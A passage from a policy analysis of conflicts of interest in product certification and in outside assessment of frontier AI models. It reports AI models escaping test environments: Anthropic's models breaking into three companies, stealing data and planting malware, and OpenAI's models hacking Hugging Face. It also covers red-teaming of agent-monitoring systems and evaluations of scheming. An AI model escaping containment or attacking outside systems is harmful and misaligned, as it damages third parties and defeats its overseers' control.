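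On appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2010) supported SAIC, arguing that disclosing conflicts had never been a condition of payment and that the government would otherwise misuse the False Claims Act to police conflict-of-interest clauses. In December 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the first argument. It held that an invoice can be false if the contractor conceals a breach that matters to the government's decision to pay, even if the contract does not expressly make payment depend on compliance.

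The appeal court nevertheless overturned the false-claims verdict because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. He had allowed jurors to combine what different SAIC employees knew and so find that the company knew about a conflict that no single employee understood. His instructions on damages had also led them to treat SAIC's advice as worthless, without requiring the government to show how much the conflict had reduced its value. The court left the breach-of-contract verdict in place. Courthouse News reported that in 2013, nine years after the government first sued, a judge ruled that SAIC still had to face the false-claims allegations.

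The ruling on employees' knowledge makes enforcement harder against large groups. If a company's testing team does not know that a colleague in another office sells advice to the same developer, the government may be unable to prove that anyone knowingly made a false claim. It could still win by showing that the company recklessly failed to check. A frontier contract could make recklessness easier to prove by requiring the assessor to keep a central list of its clients and to certify that it has searched the list.

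A stricter rule would have helped only if someone had enforced it. A ban on work for the nuclear industry would have excluded the British Nuclear Fuels project, but SAIC already had a duty to disclose such ties and, according to the government, did not. The Oak Ridge project was at least visible to another federal agency, so the NRC could have discovered it by asking.

The government's case concerned the appearance of bias, and the government did not need to prove that SAIC had slanted its advice. Conflict rules have to work this way because biased advice often looks like an honest difference of opinion. As a result, the case shows how disclosure can fail, but not that the public was worse off.

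### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. These authorized representatives are supposed to protect the FAA's interests, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50. The arrangement resembles the firewalled toy laboratories described earlier, except that the certifying employees are spread through the company instead of working in a separate laboratory.

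Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight-control software, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. False readings from that sensor activated the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure conducted the main congressional investigation. The Democratic majority's staff wrote its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report identified five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Three concerned Boeing itself: production pressure, faulty design assumptions, and a culture of concealment. The other two were "conflicted representation", meaning the position of the authorized representatives, and Boeing's influence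 over the FAA.

Business Jet Traveler describes several cases from the report in which authorized representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, for example, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

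The FAA's own staff were also under pressure. According to the committee, FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020). Those managers were public employees, and Boeing could not have replaced the FAA with a more lenient regulator, but neither fact protected their judgement from a dominant company with far more engineers and a strong interest in the timetable.

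In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve the members of a manufacturer's certification unit and to assign its own safety advisers to them. Managers who interfere with the unit's work can face civil penalties. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about certain critical design features before it delegates any work on them.

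The Act kept delegation but tried to protect the people who do the delegated work. In February 2024, an expert panel it created reported that Boeing's new management structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about salaries and temporary layoffs. A manufacturer still employs its certification staff even if it changes who supervises them.

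A stricter independence rule would more likely have made a difference in this case than in the other three. A rule like Article 31 would have excluded Boeing's employees, and an outside engineer with the same concerns would have had less to fear from reporting them. But the rule might not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing understood MCAS better than anyone else and withheld information about it, so an outside engineer might never have had those concerns. The FAA would also have needed many more experts to replace the authorized representatives.

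A frontier developer's own test laboratory would carry a similar risk, even if its staff could report pressure confidentially. The regulator would also need a say in staff pay and dismissals.

### The certifiers of Grenfell Tower's cladding

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread through cladding and insulation added in a refurbishment. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers had manipulated fire tests and misled their customers. It also criticised two private assessors, the Building Research Establishment (BRE) and the British Board of Agrément (BBA).

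BRE, a government laboratory until its privatisation in 1997, ran fire tests for manufacturers. The BBA issued certificates describing how builders could use a product. Manufacturers chose and paid both bodies. The two bodies' independence conditions came mainly from accreditation standards of the kind that notified bodies use, and UKAS, the national accreditation body, was responsible for checking that they met them.

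In 2014 Celotex, which made most of the insulation later used on Grenfell Tower, had the Building Research Establishment (BRE) test a wall containing its product after an earlier test had failed. The new wall included fire-resistant boards in critical positions to make sure it passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards, so readers could not tell that the result depended on extra protection. The Grenfell inquiry called BRE "complicit" in Celotex's strategy to mislead the market.

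The inquiry also found that BRE staff had advised two competing clients, Celotex and Kingspan, on how best to meet the criteria for a test that BRE had largely designed and would itself carry out. BRE had published those criteria and also advised the government on fire safety. According to the inquiry, BRE had sometimes put accommodating existing customers ahead of rigour and public safety.

The inquiry mainly criticised the BBA for incompetence. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, did not give the BBA its test results showing that the panels performed much worse in a fire when folded into box-shaped "cassettes", the form used at Grenfell. The BBA did not warn of this difference in its certificate. The inquiry saw an underlying conflict between the BBA's need to attract and keep customers and its duty to investigate rigorously. It also found that UKAS had relied too much on the candour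 of the bodies it accredited.

A strict ban on advising clients would have barred BRE from helping with the tests. If a public body had assigned the assessors, BRE would have had less reason to please Celotex. Neither change would have given the BBA the results Arconic was hiding. The inquiry therefore recommended that manufacturers be required to give a regulator a product's full testing history, including failures. A frontier developer could face the same duty for its own dangerous-capability tests.

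The inquiry also wanted a single construction regulator to assess products and issue certificates. The UK government agreed in February 2025 to create a regulator, but decided it should not test or certify products because this would create a new conflict of interest. A body that issues a certificate may be slow to admit that the certificate was wrong, but that risk seems easier to manage than a certifier's fear of losing customers. For instance, the regulator could give certification and enforcement to separate departments.

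### Comparing the four cases

In each case, someone withheld information from the assessor, the regulator or the public. PIP concealed its gel, SAIC allegedly concealed its other work, Boeing's representatives kept concerns inside the company, and the cladding and insulation makers hid unfavourable tests. An independent assessor is more willing to act on such information, but must first obtain it.

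| Case | Independence arrangement | What went wrong | Official finding | Would a stricter independence rule have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP and TÜV Rheinland | Standing rule, manufacturer chose and paid | Auditors missed a switch to unauthorised gel | French courts found a breach of duty, German courts did not | Probably not. Surprise visits or a check of purchases would have |
| SAIC and the NRC | Disclosure duty in each contract, agency chose and paid | Contractor allegedly did not disclose five conflicts | Breach of contract upheld, false-claims verdict overturned | Only if officials had checked for undisclosed ties |
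| Boeing 737 MAX | Manufacturer's employees certified for the regulator | Representatives did not pass on concerns, and FAA managers overruled experts | House committee found conflicts of interest and poor oversight | Possibly, if outsiders had obtained the same information |
| Grenfell Tower | Accreditation standards, manufacturers chose and paid | Misleading test report and certificates | Inquiry found BRE complicit and the BBA incompetent | Partly. The BBA would still have lacked Arconic's results |

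The table cannot show which arrangement is safest. Courts and inquiries usually investigate after something has gone badly wrong, while an assessor that refuses a certificate rarely attracts attention. TÜV Rheinland, BRE and the FAA have assessed many other products. One scandal is consistent with a failure rate of one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and these investigations do not narrow that range.

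The cases also over-represent failures that leave good evidence. Investigators could compare PIP's purchases with its output and read Boeing's internal messages. An assessor that asked a valued client slightly easier questions might leave no such evidence, and nobody would investigate if no accident followed.

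## How frontier model assessors depend on developers today

The best-known outside assessors of frontier models are three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). None of them certifies models under EU law, which does not give notified bodies that role. All five need a developer's cooperation to test its model before release.

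### Where the money comes from

METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and has not accepted money from AI companies. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for assessing risks. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

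METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it was once less strict. Barnes, who founded METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She named free model access as another conflicting incentive, and developers still give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for model use.

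Apollo Research specialises in "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It asks its clients to pay a fair market price. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses payment that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also removes staff with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation.

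Apollo Research began with philanthropic support, including startup funding from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission, because it expected demand to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a team to build tools that monitor AI coding agents.

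The table combines these statements with January 2026 size estimates from Brundage and colleagues, who put the whole field at a few hundred full-time specialists.

| Assessor | Size | Main sources of money | Other relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 21–50 staff | Donations | Advises the EU's AI Office, helped propose developers' safety policies |
| Apollo Research | About 15–20 staff | Client fees, investors, some philanthropy | Builds monitoring tools, does joint research with developers, advises governments |
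| Irregular | No estimate | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | UK government | Helps fund METR |
| CAISI | Much smaller budget than UK AISI | US government | Works on standards |

METR receives no fees from developers, but they can withdraw its access to their models. Suppose an assessor receives $30 million a year from donors and uses $6 million of it for work on one developer's unreleased models. If that developer withdraws access, the assessor can no longer do that part of the work its donors wanted. Refusing fees therefore reduces an assessor's dependence on developers but does not end it.

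### Access and publication

Developers decide how much an assessor can see. Most assessors get what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access: they can send a model questions and read its answers. They rarely have more than a few weeks to test a model before its release, and sometimes only days. UK AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo have all had deeper access in some tests, such as to versions of a model with fewer safeguards or to the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

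Even a cooperative developer can spoil a test. Brundage and colleagues describe developers that updated a model halfway through an evaluation, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. An assessor may not be able to detect the change, and if it does detect it, it has to ask the same developer for more time.

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR described its pre-release tests as informal and said it had no formal access commitments from developers. METR has since published evaluations of unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Repeated access is a good sign, but it doesn't give an assessor an enforceable right to continued access after a critical report.

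The public knows even less about who may review findings before publication, because the contracts that decide this are usually confidential. OpenAI has released excerpts from its testing agreements, according to Brundage and colleagues, but some developers do not name their assessors. Google DeepMind often mentions outside tests without saying who ran them, and it is unclear whether those assessors may discuss the work.

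A developer has good reasons to see an assessor's draft, since it may need to correct a mistake or remove instructions that would help someone build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues would let developers review drafts at fixed points and would keep a record of their objections. They also describe a useful check on redactions, in which METR read the full version of one Anthropic safety document and could then tell the public whether the cuts were reasonable. Each contract determines whether the developer can also block an unwelcome finding.

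METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover funding, relationships with developers, and unreleased models. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer but prevents outsiders from counting the assessments that never led to a public report.

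### The developers' own account

In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, said its members use outside assessors to confirm a developer's own tests, apply different methods to the same question, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work, and developers use it at the times and depths they consider most useful.

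The third purpose is close to consultancy. Suppose a lab hires a biosecurity firm to design its internal test for dangerous biological knowledge, then asks the same firm to confirm that the test measures the right thing. The firm would be reviewing its own design. The Forum's report separates the two kinds of work by purpose but does not bar one firm from doing both.

The Forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree about who is independent enough and how much access assessors should have. The Forum would let a developer's own staff carry out some open-ended assessments if those staff are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that did the original work. Brundage and colleagues do not count internal audit teams as independent. They also want auditors to have deep access, while the Forum would give assessors only the minimum information they need.

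According to both accounts, there are too few qualified assessors, and the field lacks settled standards and stable funding. Developers benefit from this argument because it supports a flexible, voluntary system. But assessors' own staff, who helped write Brundage and colleagues' paper, make the same point, so the shortage is probably real.

### A hypothetical test against Article 31

A legislature could copy paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 31 and replace "high-risk AI systems" with "frontier models". An assessor would then have to be independent of the developer and its competitors. It also could not design, develop, market or use frontier models, or do consultancy that conflicts with its judgement. No such rule exists, so not meeting it would not mean that an assessor had done anything wrong.

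METR would probably satisfy most of paragraph 4. As a nonprofit it has no shareholders, and it takes no money from developers. The main doubt is the free tokens developers give it. When METR uses a developer's tokens to test that developer's model, they are a form of access. But METR also uses tokens for research and engineering, where they may replace something it would otherwise have to buy. METR calls the tokens "significant" on its About page but doesn't give their value, so an authority would have to ask.

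Paragraph 5's ban on use would disqualify METR and every other assessor in the field unless the copied rule exempted testing. According to METR's *Careers*, METR also helped propose the kind of safety policy that most major developers have since adopted. This past advice is less of a problem because paragraph 5 covers only current activities. Reviewing policies that many companies adapted from a general idea is also a weaker case of self-review than reviewing a policy METR wrote for one client.

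An authority would need to look closely at the advice assessors now give developers. METR has recommended changes to the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and published OpenAI's response. An authority could treat this as part of an assessment, because METR was commenting on weaknesses it had found. If METR designed the replacement tests, that would look more like consultancy.

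Apollo's fees would not disqualify it if "independent" allows ordinary payment for assessments. Its investors would not disqualify it either, unless one of them is a developer or another company that paragraph 4 covers. Apollo has named many of its investors but did not say in its announcement whether any also own shares in developers, and Article 31 would not require it to disclose this.

Apollo's monitoring tools are a bigger obstacle. Apollo is giving priority to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which could include the developers it assesses. Suppose Lab A buys the monitor and cites it as a reason that a new agent is safe to release. If Apollo then assessed that agent, it would be judging its own product. An authority could reasonably disqualify Apollo under the general ban on conflicting activities, even though the monitor is not a frontier model.

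Joint research could also break the rule. Apollo is still acting as an assessor if it and a developer only measure how a model behaves, but it is arguably taking part in development if their work changes how the developer trains its next model.

Apollo keeps its product staff in a separate team, but paragraph 5 would apply to the whole company. Apollo has also reserved one of its three board seats, and a second if the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. This may well help Apollo resist commercial pressure, but Article 31 has no exception for well-governed companies that sell conflicting products. Apollo might satisfy the wording by moving the product team into a sister company, which Article 31 does not mention, but the two companies would still have a common financial interest.

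There is too little information to classify Irregular. Brundage and colleagues list it among the specialised private assessors and note that it sometimes publishes details of its evaluations, but they do not describe its owners, income or other services. Ownership by a developer would disqualify it under paragraph 4. Helping a developer build the defences it tests would probably disqualify it under paragraph 5. Ordinary testing fees would not disqualify it under either paragraph, even if most of them came from one client.

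### Stricter safeguards for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter independence requirements for more thorough audits. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's result.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | Independence requirements | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, with the developer's statements largely taken on trust | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
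| AAL-2 | Months | The auditor's own evidence, including internal records and staff interviews | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue, published terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Checks designed to catch deliberate deception, down to the hardware | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

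They consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks to be one of the first AAL-1 audits. At this level, an auditor could report finding no sign of a certain danger in three weeks of tests, but could not rule out that the developer had an undisclosed, riskier model. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the model it examined is the one customers use.

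The weakest independence requirements therefore apply where auditors rely most on the developer's word. This is practical because stricter conditions would exclude some of the few assessors who can do the work now. But an AAL-1 auditor has to make many judgements on limited evidence, so client pressure can more easily influence the result. Having someone other than the developer pay the auditor would be useful well before AAL-3.

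Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors, in all audits, from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Audit firms would also have to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often cap the fees from one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. That limit would be hard to meet in this market, since an assessor whose fees came equally from six developers would get almost 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that assessors could take clients elsewhere in the AI industry.

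They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the US board that inspects auditors of listed companies. It would set standards, examine completed audits and withdraw accreditation from poor performers. They list several alternatives for paying auditors, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but do not choose between them because there is little evidence. They wanted progress on this question by the end of 2026.

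### Tests that reached real companies

An assessor with no conflicts of interest can still run a dangerous test. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after an unnamed contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware in another.

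Nobody detected these break-ins until Anthropic found them months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic and its contractor share responsibility for what happened. According to this account, the contractor made the internet connection, but Anthropic supplied the models and had records that revealed the break-ins. Either could have checked beforehand that the test environment had no route to the internet, and monitored it during the test.

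A ban on consulting or ownership would not have prevented the mistake. Article 31's competence requirement is more relevant, although it does not specifically cover this kind of accident. A frontier rule could require the developer and the assessor to confirm separately that a test environment is isolated. It could also give a named person the power to stop the test, and require both parties to report any escape to a public authority.

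Independence also matters after an accident. A contractor that hopes for more work has a reason not to contradict its client's account in public, even if it disagrees about who was at fault, and the developer may emphasise the contractor's mistake if it investigates its own accident. An outside investigator should therefore have access to both organisations' records.

Assessors also need to protect what developers give them. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key to public models. In the other, which began in May, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, and it has since tightened its security rules. Weak security would give a developer a legitimate reason to refuse access even to an independent assessor.

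### Evaluators who work inside the developer

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such "embedded" evaluators would see a model while the developer is still training it and using it internally.

Apollo Research argued later that month that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as employees, to check specific safety claims and to report publicly. It would gain business if developers accepted this argument, but the argument is sound, because an assessor that first sees a model shortly before release cannot observe what the model did during training.

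METR had already tried something similar on a small scale. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October it published the results of a similar three-week test of OpenAI's system, which a METR staff member carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests found new weaknesses.

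The first larger project is a pilot between Apollo Research and OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) describes six evaluators working for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use of models. That is about 100 weeks of work, compared with six weeks for the two-person test of OpenAI's monitoring system. The pilot includes public reports and openness about the limits of Apollo's work.

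Evaluators who stay that long learn which records exist and which engineers can explain them. They can also notice when people don't follow the official procedure. PIP's auditors might have found the missing gel sooner if they had known the factory this well and could have visited its purchasing department unannounced.

But closeness also makes it harder to be strict. The evaluators spend their days with the people whose work they judge and may hope to join them later. Short and colleagues found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when one of the team had been to the factory before. Familiarity may have made them more lenient, though the factories may also have improved. Embedded evaluators are still better protected than the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator, because a separate organisation employs the evaluators and sets their salaries.

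The evaluators' employer can also come to depend on a developer. Six people would have been at least 30% of Apollo's staff in January, before it expanded. If OpenAI is also a possible customer for Apollo's monitoring tools, Apollo has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with it.

The value of the September pledges will depend on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and who can dismiss them. A fixed term that the developer could not end early would protect evaluators from dismissal after a critical finding. Sending each report to a public authority and the developer at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act would require of IVOs, would make the report harder to suppress. The evaluators' employer could also replace one team member every few months, so that the team always includes someone who is not yet used to the developer's habits.

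### Most of the experts work for developers

Strict independence rules could exclude the people who know best how to test frontier models. Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield support licensed assessors but acknowledge that most frontier safety expertise is inside the companies building the models. Many of these experts own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that people who leave a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, and that excluding all shareholders could leave too few auditors. The EU developed a shortage of medical-device certifiers when requirements grew faster than the supply.

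An independent assessor is not much use if it misses serious flaws. Suppose an assessor with close ties to developers finds 80% of serious flaws and reports 70% of those, so the public learns about 56%. A fully independent but less skilled assessor that finds 40% and reports them all does worse. But if client pressure cuts the first assessor's reporting rate to 40%, the public learns about only 32%, and the independent assessor does better. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for frontier AI.

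Freedman and Hadfield reply that METR, Apollo, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, security companies and large audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, and that more would follow if the law required and rewarded independent assessment. This is partly convincing. An audit firm can check whether a developer followed its release procedure, but far fewer people can design a test for a model that may be hiding what it can do.

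Public funding could help assessors compete for experienced testers, though it would not quickly increase their number. METR offers salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, but Barnes wrote that its fundraising limited its recruitment as pay at those companies rose sharply. A government could afford the audits. At $1 million each, two AAL-2 audits a year for each of six developers would cost $12 million, much less than METR raised in six months.

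Cooling-off periods need more care in a field that changes this quickly. If a specialist has to wait a year after leaving a developer, some of what she knows about its models will be out of date by the time she returns. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. For example, a developer's former engineer could explain how to read its monitoring logs, while someone without that history led the audit and drew conclusions from them.

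Developers could also share expertise through secondment, in which an employer lends someone to another organisation for a time. An engineer from Lab B could spend a year at a government institute building test software or training its staff. She should not assess models from Lab B, which she will return to, or from its competitors, so there would be almost no frontier models she could assess. The institute would also have to keep its secret test questions from her, since Lab B could use them to prepare its next model.

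Separating advice from assessment excludes fewer people, because specialists can stay in the field and choose one role. It still has a drawback when there are so few developers. If three of six developers bought Apollo's monitoring tools and Apollo could not assess those three, it would lose half of its possible assessment clients. It might reasonably decide that selling tools was the better business. A government that wanted Apollo to remain an assessor would then have to offer it enough assessment work to make up for the lost tool sales.
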